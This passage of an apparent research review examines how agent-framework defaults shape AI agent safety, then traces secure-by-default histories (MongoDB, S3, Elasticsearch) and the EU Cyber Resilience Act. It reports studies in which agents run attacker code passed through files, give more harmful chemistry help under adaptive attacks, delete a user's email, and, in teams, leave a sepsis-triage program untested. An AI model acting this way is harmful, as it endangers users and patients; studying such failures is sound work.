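| LangGraph | 60.0% | 73.3% | 95.8% |
| LlamaIndex | 93.8% | 85.4% | 94.7% |

LangGraph, from the makers of LangChain, had the worst result with Gemini and the best with Claude. On average, the gap between the best and worst framework for a given model was 20.1 percentage points, and the gap between the best and worst model in a given framework was 16.8. In a similar test about real estate, the gaps were 16.0 and 17.6. Emde and colleagues warn that such results are noisy and advise against ranking individual pairs. Still, integrators who spend far more time choosing a model than choosing a framework are probably dividing their time badly.

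Newer models may be less sensitive to the framework, at least for direct requests. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put 50 harmful chemistry requests to several GPT models, alone and inside five agent systems built for scientific research. GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful help with 2% of the requests. Its rate rose to 72% inside a system called DrugAgent but stayed at 2% inside another, STELLA. None of the five systems raised the rate for the newer GPT-6-Luna when the request was direct. But under an attack that adapted its wording to the model's replies, GPT-6-Luna's rate rose from 2% alone to between 8% and 30%, depending on the system. Another language model, not a chemist, judged which answers were harmful.

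### A large study that found little effect

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models and found that the software around a model made little difference to safety scores on average. The study compared direct questions with three scaffolds, which are generic arrangements for repeating model calls or splitting them up. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in safety scores, compared with 15.1% for the choice of question set. Gringras registered the main analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

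Two of the three scaffolds changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, apparently because it dropped the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions.

The averages don't show some large effects in opposite directions. One set of questions tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The scaffold that split up questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on this set by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

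The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Gringras tested models' answers to questions about bias, truthfulness and similar topics. The studies that found large effects mostly tested agents under attack, often with tools, where the framework determines what text reaches the model and what happens to its reply. A framework may therefore have a large effect on whether an agent runs a stranger's file, even if it has little effect on how a model answers questions like those Gringras asked.

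### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

The way a framework divides work among agents can also shape their behaviour. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight coders) that all ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions called for it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

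With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at three points. A company could not have predicted either result from the model's general ability.

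The transcripts suggest that coders in a team tended to finish their own module and leave the whole system untested. When an agent in a team noticed that the program was missing patients, it was less likely to attempt a fix than an agent working alone. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the recommender. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed had described their own work similarly.

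Srinivasan and colleagues then had the project manager name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 points over the ordinary team, although it worked unevenly on two of the five models. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to about 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable arrangement on both tasks. Neither telling every coder to take responsibility for safety nor having the agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap.

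These experiments used only Claude models and a single framework that the researchers wrote, so they compare ways of setting up a team rather than frameworks. But many integrators start from a ready-made team, and whoever writes that template decides whether any agent is responsible for the work as a whole. Leaving out a safety lead is therefore a default too, and a maintainer can change it fairly easily.

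### Why the model is rarely the whole explanation

In tests by Triedman and colleagues, GPT-4o never complied when users directly asked it to run malicious code. But when the attack arrived through a file and AutoGen passed it along, the same model executed the attacker's code in up to 97% of runs. An integrator who relied on a lab's truthful report of the first result would be badly misled about the second.

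The labs still bear some responsibility. In the travel test, changing the model within LangGraph changed the result by almost 36 points, and GPT-6-Luna's better results on direct chemistry requests suggest that training can remove some of a framework's effect. A lab that sells a model for use in agents can foresee that people will use it in popular frameworks, and can test the model in them.

The results don't show that the maintainers are at fault either, because each study changed a whole package at once, including prompts, tools and the order of steps. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which parts caused the changes they saw. Blaming one default would require rerunning the same agent with only that setting changed, as with MJ Rathbun's personality file.

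For now, the integrator is usually best placed to catch a bad combination of model and framework, because it picks both. If the company behind the clinic's booking agent switches to a cheaper model, it can no longer rely much on its earlier safety tests, even though it hasn't changed the framework. Maintainers could reduce the testing integrators need to do by publishing results for their default set-up with the most popular models. Otherwise, thousands of integrators would repeat the same tests or, more likely, skip them.

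### What public agent code shows

The best direct evidence on whether builders change defaults would be a count of projects that kept the default approval, sandbox or login setting. Three surveys of agent projects cover related questions but don't provide that count.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 popular open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026. Of the 148 in which an agent could run commands, 137 (93%) had some kind of approval or authorisation control in their code, and 103 (70%) had some kind of sandbox. The approval and authorisation category includes a login on a programming interface as well as a prompt before a risky command. The study recorded whether a control existed, but not whether it was on by default or whether anyone had changed it.

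Of the 157 projects, 137 had ordinary software tests, but only eight had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. A builder who never tries such an attack is unlikely to discover that an inherited setting offers no protection against it.

A second survey, *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), scanned 6,549 Python projects built on eight frameworks for loops that could keep calling a model or tool with no effective limit. It confirmed 68 such failures in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the projects scanned. That count is a minimum, because a check against other tools found seven more failures that the scanner had missed.

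The scanner treated a loop as safe if the framework's default limit would stop it, so the result doesn't show that 99% of builders set their own limits. In one project that it flagged by mistake, a default limit of three rounds kept the loop under control. The low rate may show that builders are careful, or that several frameworks have sensible defaults which careless builders never change. The study can't separate these two explanations, but if the second is right, this is the best available example of a default preventing harm.

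For *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks. They describe a LangGraph program in which two agents hand work back and forth with no exit condition. The framework accepts the program without an error. They link it to a run that cost $47,000 when it should have cost less than $50. LangGraph also limits repeated steps, so the cost of such a loop depends partly on that limit.

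This collection can't show how often builders keep defaults, because Chen and colleagues excluded reports about configuration. Including them might not have helped much, since people report problems when something breaks, and a missing login doesn't break anything until a stranger finds it.

Internet scans have found old releases among exposed OpenClaw panels, which shows that people keep running outdated software, but the scans don't show whether those people ever considered its settings.

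### Developers and defaults in general

Research on older software supports the belief that users leave most settings at their defaults. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, studied the configurations of thousands of customers of a commercial storage system and hundreds of users of two open-source programs. Depending on the program, a majority of users had set only 6.1% to 16.7% of the options. Up to 54.1% of the options were rarely set by anyone.

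The finding bears on foreseeability because a maintainer who can expect most users to keep a setting can also expect its consequences to show up in use. That makes it hard to describe the setting as merely a suggestion. An unchanged option doesn't prove neglect, however, since many users may have kept a value because it suited them. Most of the options also had nothing to do with security.

Naiakshina and colleagues tested developers' behaviour more directly in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018) by asking 40 computer science students to write the registration code for a website. They told half of them to store users' passwords securely and didn't mention security to the others. Fourteen of the 20 students given this instruction attempted a secure solution. Only two of the others did, and neither succeeded.

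The researchers also varied the framework. Some students used Spring, which has built-in support for storing passwords safely, and others used JavaServer Faces, where they had to write that part themselves. Spring's built-in support didn't help students who never thought to use it. A safety feature that developers must look for is therefore very different from a safe default, even though a maintainer can truthfully say that the framework "supports" both.

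Many students said afterwards that they would have protected the passwords if they had been working for a real company. A follow-up, *If You Want, I Can Store the Encrypted Password* (2019), tested that claim by hiring freelance developers online for a similar task. The freelancers also generally failed to store passwords securely unless the client asked.

These experiments involved small groups, a single task and no agents. They also tested whether developers add a missing protection, which takes more work than changing an existing setting. Even so, the results count against any maintainer who leaves a protection off and relies on integrators to turn it on. The clinic's booking company asked its developers for a product that books appointments. The experiments suggest that many developers would not have thought to put a login on the control page unless somebody asked for one.

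### Why defaults persist

The most obvious reason builders keep defaults is that changing them takes effort. A builder has to know that a setting exists, work out what it does and test that changing it breaks nothing else. Some of the developers exposed by LangChain's secrets setting may never have known it existed.

Builders have more reason to make the effort of changing a strict default, such as AutoGen's Docker requirement, than a permissive one, because the strict default gets in their way. They may therefore loosen a strict setting within the first hour but leave a permissive one in place for years, though nobody appears to have measured this across agent frameworks.

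Whoever publishes an example also sets a default in practice, whatever the framework's own code does. Builders usually start from a quickstart page or sample project, and its settings then become the product's settings, as could happen with PraisonAI's configuration file. One of the unlimited loops that Hou and colleagues found was in a blueprint for virtual assistants published under NVIDIA's name. Anyone who built on that version without checking the loop would have inherited it.

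Builders may also keep a setting because they trust the maintainer's judgement. This is often sensible, since the maintainer knows the software better. But the maintainer may have chosen the value for a quick trial on a laptop, while the builder takes it as advice for a public server. A comment beside the setting explaining its intended use would prevent much of this confusion and take almost no effort to write.

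AI coding assistants could strengthen all of these effects. An assistant trained on old documentation may reproduce its examples, including settings that the maintainer has since changed. It may also write the old value into the new program explicitly, so that a later, safer default never takes effect. The person who asked for the program may not read the code. But an assistant can also read through a long list of settings that a person might skim, and it might add a login that a hurried developer would have left out.

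The surveys by Dai and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues don't report separate results for AI-written code, so they can't show which effect is stronger. Researchers could test this inexpensively by asking several AI assistants to build the same booking agent many times, half the time with documentation whose example has the login on and half the time with a copy that has it off. If the finished programs followed the example, whoever wrote the documentation would bear much more responsibility.

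### The study that would connect defaults to harm

None of this research follows a default from its release through the products built on it to see whether it caused harm. The framework comparisons measure behaviour in a laboratory, the surveys examine code that may never have run, and the incident reports don't count similar agents that caused no trouble.

A better study would begin with a default that changed on a known date, such as AutoGen's use of Docker or PraisonAI's login. Researchers would collect projects built on versions from before and after the change and record how each one handled the setting.

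| The setting in the project's code | What it suggests about the builder | What happens if the maintainer tightens the default |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Inherited the default, perhaps without noticing | The project becomes safer when it upgrades |
| Written out with the default value | Chose it, or copied it from an example | The old value stays |
| Looser than the default | Removed a protection | The looser value stays |
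| Stricter than the default | Added a protection | Probably little |

Software could do part of this work. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that checks agent code and MCP configuration files for problems such as missing sandboxes and logins. It found 40 of 42 known weaknesses in a set of samples, with six false alarms. People would still have to check the results and interview some builders, because code can't show whether someone left a setting alone on purpose.

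Public code also can't show which settings are in use on live systems. The researchers would need integrators and operators to report those settings, including any that a hosting company had changed. They could also run an experiment in which developers receive copies of a framework that differ only in whether the login is on by default. This would separate the effect of the default from the effect of who picks each framework. Half of the developers in each group could use an AI assistant.

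The last stage would follow the live systems for a year or more and record break-ins, unwanted deletions, runaway bills and harm to outsiders. Serious incidents are probably rare, so the study would have to be large. If 1% of agents with a loose default caused an incident each year and a strict default halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few academic teams could recruit that many, but a large hosting company or a foundation with several popular projects might.

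If the researchers found a clinic's control panel open to the internet, they would also be ethically obliged to warn the clinic rather than wait to see whether a stranger got in. The warning would change the outcome they were trying to measure. They could still record how long each operator took to close the panel and who had to help, which would provide some of the missing evidence on repair.

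## MongoDB and other software that became secure by default

The history of MongoDB, a free database, is a close parallel for agent frameworks, whose defaults nobody has followed from release to harm. By default, early versions of MongoDB accepted connections from any network and required no login. Attackers wiped tens of thousands of MongoDB servers in early 2017, and the database's maker changed the default that December. Scans from before and after the change give a rough idea of its effect.

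### A default that took years to change

The company had more than one warning. A user pointed out in an early request on MongoDB's bug tracker that anyone in the world could reach a new installation, and asked for it to listen only on the local machine. Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* dates a similar report by Roman Shtylman to February 2012 and notes that the company took more than two years to act on it.

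From version 2.6, released in 2014, MongoDB's official packages for the main Linux systems accepted only local connections by default. According to MongoDB's release notes, other downloads accepted remote connections by default until version 3.6.

Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) explains that the open setting let developers try a database quickly on their own machines. It became dangerous when they installed the database the same way on a public server.

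In January 2017, attackers began searching Shodan for open databases, connecting without a password, deleting the contents and leaving a ransom note. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported that at least 29,000 databases had been erased by 10 January. Rapid7 scanned the internet that month and found about 56,000 MongoDB servers, half of them held to ransom. Some were only test databases. Hardly anyone who paid got their data back, partly because rival attackers kept replacing one another's notes.

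MongoDB's first reply put the burden on users. In ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware*, its spokesman Nilsson calls the attacks preventable and adds, "You need to use these features correctly". This was accurate, since the software had a login and the manual explained how to turn it on, but it was a poor defence because the company had paid staff, had known about the problem for five years and could fix it by changing one setting.

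By the end of the year, the company had changed its position. In *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features*, Ottenheimer wrote that the balance of speed and safety users expect "can only be achieved with secure-by-default configurations". Version 3.6 accepted only local connections by default, regardless of how the owner installed it. Upgraded servers kept any network setting the owner had saved. If there was none, the server switched to the new default, which could cut off the owner's own applications.

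MongoDB 3.6 still didn't require a login. Eliot Horowitz, the company's technology chief, said in The Next Web's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017) that if owners turned on networking without a login, "we can't help you at that point". But MongoDB could have helped by making the database refuse outside connections until the owner set a password, as Redis had done since 2016.

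### How much of the fall the change explains

Cyclonis' *One Hacker Wiped Data From Nearly Half of All MongoDB Databases* reports a July 2020 estimate from Shadowserver, a group that scans for insecure machines. *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back* (Morag, 2026) gives a count made with Shodan in January 2026.

| Date | MongoDB servers open without a login | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Nearly 30,000 | Shodan |
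| December 2015 | At least 35,000 | Shodan |
| January 2017 | At least 29,000 (the number wiped) | KrebsOnSecurity |
| July 2020 | About 23,000 | Shadowserver, via Cyclonis |
| January 2026 | About 3,100 | Morag |

Different scanners get different totals, so small changes mean little. Students at Saarland University found nearly 40,000 exposed servers in February 2015, according to SecurityWeek, five months before Shodan counted 30,000. But the drop to 3,100 is too large to be explained by differences between scanners. A separate scan by Netlas (2025) supports this, as it found 4,334 servers that exposed their administrative or test databases.

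The number of open servers had not visibly fallen by the end of 2015, despite the 2014 change to the Linux packages. In Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!*, about 38% of the open servers running one of the five most common versions had version 3.0, which came after the safer packages. Shodan concluded that many people were loosening the default or keeping old configuration files. Some probably were, but others may have used a download that was still open by default.

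Version 3.6 closed that gap but changed nothing for anyone who used the Linux packages. For this reason, Percona, which sells its own version of MongoDB, did not think the change was "that big of a deal".

The total number of visible servers is also evidence against a large effect. If the new default had kept most owners off the internet, the total should have dropped. Cyclonis's figures imply about 49,000 visible servers in 2020, while Morag found more than 200,000, of which only about 1.5% were open. Many owners evidently still put MongoDB on the internet but now restrict access to it, though version 3.6 did not require them to.

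The default may have helped indirectly, since an owner who has to turn on networking is more likely to read about passwords while doing it. Years of attacks, better instructions from hosting companies and MongoDB's own cloud service, which is secure by default, probably helped too. No published scan separates these causes, but the 3.6 change most likely explains less than half of the fall.

Other people can also undo a maintainer's default. The news reader NewsBlur lost its database to an attacker after moving it into a Docker container opened the database's port to the internet, according to *Yes, the network is hostile, even yours*. Over three months, Morag found 763 container images on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made containers, that configured MongoDB to listen on every network. Most had a few hundred downloads, but two widely used projects had more than 15,000 each.

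Morag put decoy databases online without a login, and all of them held ransom notes within days. About 46% of the open servers in Morag's scan had already been wiped. Paganini (2026), in *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases*, reports a five-year study that found ransom notes on 3,525 of 3,532 exposed MongoDB servers. That rate may be much higher because the study collected cases over years, while Morag's scan captured a single moment. Either rate is high enough that a maintainer who ships an open database today can't call an attack unforeseeable.

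### Amazon S3 and Elasticsearch

Amazon S3 stores files online in containers called buckets, which have always been private by default. The leaks of the 2010s therefore came mostly from customers who had made their buckets public. In 2017, for example, a contractor for the US Republican Party exposed records on nearly 200 million voters this way.

Amazon responded by making it harder to make a bucket public by mistake. In 2018 it added Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any attempt to do so. It later turned the setting on by default for new buckets created through its website, and in April 2023 for those created by software. AWS's *Heads-Up* describes the change as automatically applying long-standing advice and doesn't mention leaks. A customer who needs a public bucket has to remove the block first, which requires a specific permission.

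AWS did not apply the new defaults to existing buckets. That avoided breaking websites that relied on public files, but buckets that customers had opened by mistake stayed open. Unlike most framework maintainers, Amazon can contact every customer, so it could have warned those owners individually.

Elasticsearch, a search database, had a problem closer to MongoDB's. Rapid7 found about 18,000 Elasticsearch servers in January 2017 and reported that attackers held 58% of them. Its maker, Elastic, charged for the login feature until version 7.1 in 2019, so owners who wanted it had to pay or build a substitute. Version 8.0 turned on logins, permissions and encryption by default in 2022.

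Elastic's *Getting started with security enabled by default in three easy steps* (2021) explains that people built a quick trial with sample data, left security for later, and put the same set-up into production when the project succeeded. Agent builders could easily do the same with a framework's quickstart page.

The automatic set-up in version 8 runs only when a new cluster (a group of Elasticsearch servers) starts for the first time. Elastic offers an upgrade assistant for older clusters, but their owners have to do part of the work. More than three years later, Netlas found 36,142 exposed Elasticsearch servers, of which about 15,000 required no login. Netlas blames older versions that administrators never fixed.

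### Pressure from governments

MongoDB, Amazon and Elastic all changed their defaults voluntarily, but in Britain the law now requires one such change. Since 29 April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned makers of internet-connected consumer devices from giving every unit the same password, such as "admin". Each device must have its own password, or the buyer must set one. In 2016, the Mirai malware had taken over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers by trying about 60 common factory passwords.

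The law also requires manufacturers to publish a contact for security reports and state how long they will supply updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But the law covers products sold to consumers, so it doesn't cover a framework downloaded from GitHub to a clinic's rented server. The password rule also appears to regulate only the passwords a product already has, not to require one, so even if the law covered PraisonAI's server, the rule might not apply because the server had no login at all. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and requires many products to have a secure default configuration.

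In January 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras, over security failures that included a fixed username and password, both "guest", in some camera software. The agency argued that D-Link had misled buyers by advertising its products as secure, and that the poor security was itself an unfair practice. In September 2017 a judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified any consumer whose data had been taken, but allowed the agency to amend the claim.

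D-Link settled in 2019 without admitting liability, and paid no fine or compensation. It agreed to run a software security programme and accept outside assessments for ten years. Most of the surviving claims against it depended on what it had promised, so an open-source maintainer who advertises nothing would be harder to pursue in this way than one whose documentation promises safety.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, relied on persuasion. Its Secure by Design campaign, launched in April 2023, asked software makers to take over security work they had left to customers. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a pledge to show progress within a year on seven goals, including fewer default passwords, with no penalty for missing a goal. More than 250 companies eventually signed.

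The campaign has since lost much of its force. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the advisers who led it, left CISA in April 2025. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a government-wide rule requiring suppliers of federal software to attest to secure development practices, leaving each agency to decide what to ask for. The campaign's published advice is still useful to maintainers who want to follow it, but it puts little pressure on others to do so.

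### Where agents differ from databases

The comparison with MongoDB works well for settings that control who can reach the software, such as the login on OpenClaw's control panel or PraisonAI's server. Almost nobody wants strangers to have access, so the strict setting barely inconveniences most users. The computer enforces it, and an outsider can check it with a scan. Maintainers have had a clear precedent since at least 2017, and explaining the setting in the manual is no longer much of an excuse for an insecure default.

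Permissions are harder to restrict by default than network connections. A database that accepts only local connections still works, but the clinic's agent can't book appointments without access to the calendar. The harm may come through access the clinic meant to grant. A login on the control panel would not have protected Summer Yue, whose own agent deleted her email.

Maintainers can still limit the damage. A mail wrapper could start with permission to read and draft messages but not delete them, and a calendar wrapper could cover one calendar instead of the whole account. The safest useful setting varies with the job, so a maintainer has to guess what most people will use the tool for. An integrator who builds only booking agents can choose a much better setting.

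The comparison is weakest when the default is a text instruction. The address 127.0.0.1 means the same thing on every computer, but "be careful with anything public" may lead to different behavior in two models, or in the same model on two occasions. Maintainers should therefore set limits in code wherever they can, and judge default instructions by testing how agents act on them.

### Do strict defaults backfire?

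Maintainers often object that users who find a default too strict will switch it off, perhaps along with other protections. The maker of RavenDB, a competing database, writes in *Database security and defaults* that users "will actively try to fight" protective measures. He cites a developer who complained that MongoDB's local-only address didn't work and the open one did. RavenDB still refuses to start in production without a login, so its maker evidently didn't consider the objection decisive.

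A question on Elastic's forum, *Can we update to 8.0 without enabling securitys*, is a more sympathetic example. The user's servers were on a private network behind a separate login, and setting up encryption risked a failed upgrade of a live system. The answer was a single line, `xpack.security.enabled: false`. This solved the problem but also turned off logins and permissions, when the user was mainly worried about the work of setting up encryption. A maintainer can reduce this kind of loss by letting people relax one protection at a time.

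These examples show that some users switch protection off, but not how many, and scans miss the owners who kept the local-only setting. A user who turns off a strict default is usually no worse off than under the old permissive one, while everyone who leaves it on is safer. There is also no sign in the MongoDB counts that the stricter default made things worse overall. AutoGen's switch to running code in Docker relied on the same reasoning.

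The objection is much more convincing for approval requests. Someone who runs MongoDB decides once whether to open it to the network, whereas a user who gets constant requests from an agent learns to click yes. Research on web browsers suggests that a warning's design matters a great deal. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that people clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's. Both browsers interrupted people far less often than a busy agent does, so click-through rates may be higher for agents.

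Asking for approval of every action is therefore a poor default, even though it looks strict. A framework could allow routine actions within narrow limits and ask for approval only when an action is hard to reverse or affects outsiders. The clinic's agent could move an appointment at the patient's request without asking anyone, but it would need the receptionist's approval to cancel a whole day's bookings or send patient details to a new address.

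## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and open-source maintainers

MongoDB, Amazon and Elastic chose to tighten their defaults. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require companies that sell software in Europe to ship it with secure defaults. This duty will apply to a company that sells a booking assistant to clinics, but usually not to the volunteers, foundations and companies that give away the framework the assistant is built on.

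### What the Act requires, and when

The Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that this duty also covers products already on the market. Most of the other duties, including the one on defaults, start on 11 December 2027.

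Annex I, the Act's list of security requirements, states that products must "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration" (quoted in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*, 2025). A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The requirement also holds only "where applicable", which depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. That leaves some room for judgement, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a manufacturer can't justify a risk by its own tolerance for risk or by the cost of fixing it.

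The meaning of "secure default" is fairly clear for network access and logins. A company that sold an agent with an open control panel and no login would struggle to defend that default. The meaning is much less clear for an agent's permissions, such as whether it may delete email without asking.

The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but Jones Day expects national authorities to consult it. Orrick describes the guidance as adopted, while *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, says formal adoption must wait for the translations. The final text keeps the main open-source rules from the Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), which explains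 many of them with examples.

According to Orrick, the final guidance treats versions of a program with different configurations as distinct products. OpenClaw's ordinary installer and its Docker version, both free, have different network settings. A company that sold two such versions would have to justify the default in each.

### Manufacturers and integrators

A manufacturer is a person or company that supplies a product under its own name as a commercial activity. It must assess the product's risks, ship it without known exploitable flaws, and fix new flaws during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* puts the maximum fine for breaking the security requirements at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

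An integrator that sells its product is the manufacturer of that product. It has to make the whole product comply, components included, but it doesn't become responsible for whether each open-source component complies by itself. It must also check the components it chooses. The European Union suggests looking at a component's history of security updates, searching public databases for known flaws, running extra tests or checking for a CE mark, the maker's declaration that the component meets EU rules. The mark won't help with most free components, because nobody has placed them on the market and stewards aren't allowed to use it.

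If the integrator finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the maintainer, fix the flaw in its own product and, where applicable, share the fix. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that, under the final guidance, the integrator doesn't have to report a flaw if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it, or if the component no longer has a maintainer.

A manufacturer can usually tighten a default without repeating the product's formal assessment, because a security update that only reduces risk isn't a "substantial modification". The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* welcomes changes that make reassessment less of a concern for routine fixes. An update that opens a new external interface may well require a new assessment, so loosening a default could be more burdensome for a manufacturer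 than tightening one.

### Stewards, maintainers and contributors

An open-source software steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular free software meant for commercial use and keeps it viable. An individual can't be a steward, as OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* points out. Foundations are the obvious candidates, but a company that publishes a free library can also be one.

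Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws, and they must cooperate with the authorities. Their reporting duties depend on what they do for the project. In the draft guidance, the Commission distinguishes three levels of support:

- A steward that only manages a project's name, events or donations doesn't have to report anything to the authorities, though it should pass on what it learns to the maintainers.
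- If it runs the project's servers or code repositories, it must report severe security incidents that affect them.
- If it also supplies engineers, it must report exploited flaws that it becomes aware of and, where appropriate, warn users.

The European Commission confirms on its open-source page that authorities can't fine stewards for breaking the Act. They can still order a steward to correct a breach.

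An individual maintainer who publishes software for free has no duties under the Act. The maintainer can accept donations and, under the draft, can charge for bundled support if the money only covers costs, including reasonable living expenses. An individual who sells the software for profit has the same duties as any other manufacturer.

Contributors have no duties either. The Commission places responsibility on whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases. Permission to change the code directly doesn't make a contributor responsible. If an outsider wrote OpenClaw's Docker file, that person wouldn't be responsible for it under the Act, which seems fair because the maintainers decided to include it.

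### When free software counts as a product

A publisher that charges for software places it on the market, but a publisher can also place free software on the market by making money from it in other ways. One of the draft's examples is a free VPN, a program for private browsing, whose users can pay for extra servers. Its publisher makes money through the program and is therefore a manufacturer. So is a publisher that requires users to hand over personal data for advertising, or that gives security fixes only to donors. Selling optional training or support separately doesn't make the free software a commercial product.

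The Commission is more generous about support and donations than parts of the Act are. The Act's introductory text lists charging more than cost for technical support and accepting donations above the cost of the software as possible signs of commercial activity. On support, the Commission relies instead on a later passage that excludes open-source software its makers don't "monetise". On donations, it relies on the sentence after the list, which exempts donations accepted without intent to make a profit. Both readings are reasonable, but a court could take a stricter view. That would most hurt a company that gives away an agent framework and earns its income from support contracts.

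Many companies publish a free "community" version alongside a paid one, often with almost identical code. The Commission treats them as separate products. The company is the manufacturer of the paid version but only a steward for the free one, because it hasn't placed the free one on the market. If an individual publishes both, the free version falls outside the Act.

The reasoning is that the Act regulates the supply of software, not how people develop or finance it. One odd result is that a company could turn on the login in its paid version, as the Act requires, and leave it off in the free one. Elastic once did something similar by charging for Elasticsearch's login. Keeping two sets of defaults takes extra work, so many companies will probably use the safer defaults in both versions, though the Act doesn't require them to.

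Agent companies may also find it hard to tell whether their free version counts as free in the Commission's sense. A library that lets users buy hosted memory or model access from its maker looks a lot like the VPN example. If an authority agreed, the maker would be a manufacturer and would have to ship the free library with a secure default. This remains uncertain because the draft has no example about agent frameworks.

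### Four worked examples

Suppose a company sells EU clinics a booking assistant to install on their own servers. The assistant uses a calendar wrapper from a volunteer and an orchestration library from another company that also sells a platform. A foundation hosts the protocol that connects them. The table shows each party's duties from December 2027.

| Party | Role | Must it make the default safe? | Must it report an exploited flaw? |
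|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer with a free calendar wrapper | None | No | No, but may do so voluntarily |
| Library company, for its free library | Steward | No | Yes, if it supplies engineers |
| Library company, for a paid platform that customers install | Manufacturer | Yes | Yes |
| Foundation, for the protocol's free software kits | Steward | No | Only if it supplies engineers |
| Company selling the booking assistant | Manufacturer | Yes, for the whole assistant | Yes, if attackers exploited it in the assistant |

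**The volunteer.** The draft gives a closely matching example of a developer who publishes a free library with a donation link. In that example, neither the developer nor the website that hosts the package has any duties, and the manufacturer that uses the library must check it. If the volunteer set up a small company to publish the wrapper, that company could become a steward even if nothing else changed. This gives individuals a reason not to incorporate, even though incorporating might help them raise money for maintenance.

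The library company has two roles, so it needs to know which version a flaw affects. If customers use the platform only through a browser, the company generally isn't the platform's manufacturer, because the Act doesn't treat a purely remote service as a product.

In the draft's closest example, a non-profit publishes a free software development kit. Its members pay fees, and their employees write code for the kit. The non-profit is the steward, and the members aren't responsible for the kit. The Model Context Protocol has a similar arrangement, so the foundation that hosts it is probably the steward of the official kits. However, the test is who publishes the kits and controls their releases, so Anthropic could be the steward instead if it actually does both.

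Either way, the Act wouldn't require the steward to make the kits check launch commands, and no authority could fine it for declining. The protocol's specification, including its former advice to support local mode "whenever possible", presumably falls outside the Act because it is a document, not software.

Suppose an attacker gets into several clinics' assistants through the library's server, which has no login. The company selling the assistant can't avoid reporting this by arguing that the server worked as designed, because the Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit.

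The company must send an early warning to its national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of becoming aware of the attack. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The company must also inform affected users. Under the guidance, the company counts as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The reporting platform doesn't yet record that moment for exploited flaws, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so the company needs to keep its own record.

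If attackers have used the flaw only against a competitor's product, the company doesn't have to notify the authorities. It still has to deal with the flaw in its own assistant and tell the library's maintainers, unless they already know.

### The duty and the power to change a default

The company selling the assistant can turn on the login for its own customers but can't change the library for everybody else. It can send its fix to the maintainers, who are free to reject it. Each seller that uses the library must find and correct the same unsafe default. With a library as widely used as LangChain, that is a lot of repeated work, even if only a small share of the projects built on it become products in the EU.

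The Act puts little direct pressure on maintainers to make defaults secure for everyone who builds on them. A steward's policy has to encourage secure development, a much weaker requirement than shipping a secure default. A dispute like the one over MCP could also continue as before. Integrators wouldn't have to report the problem again, since the kits' maintainers already knew about the launch commands.

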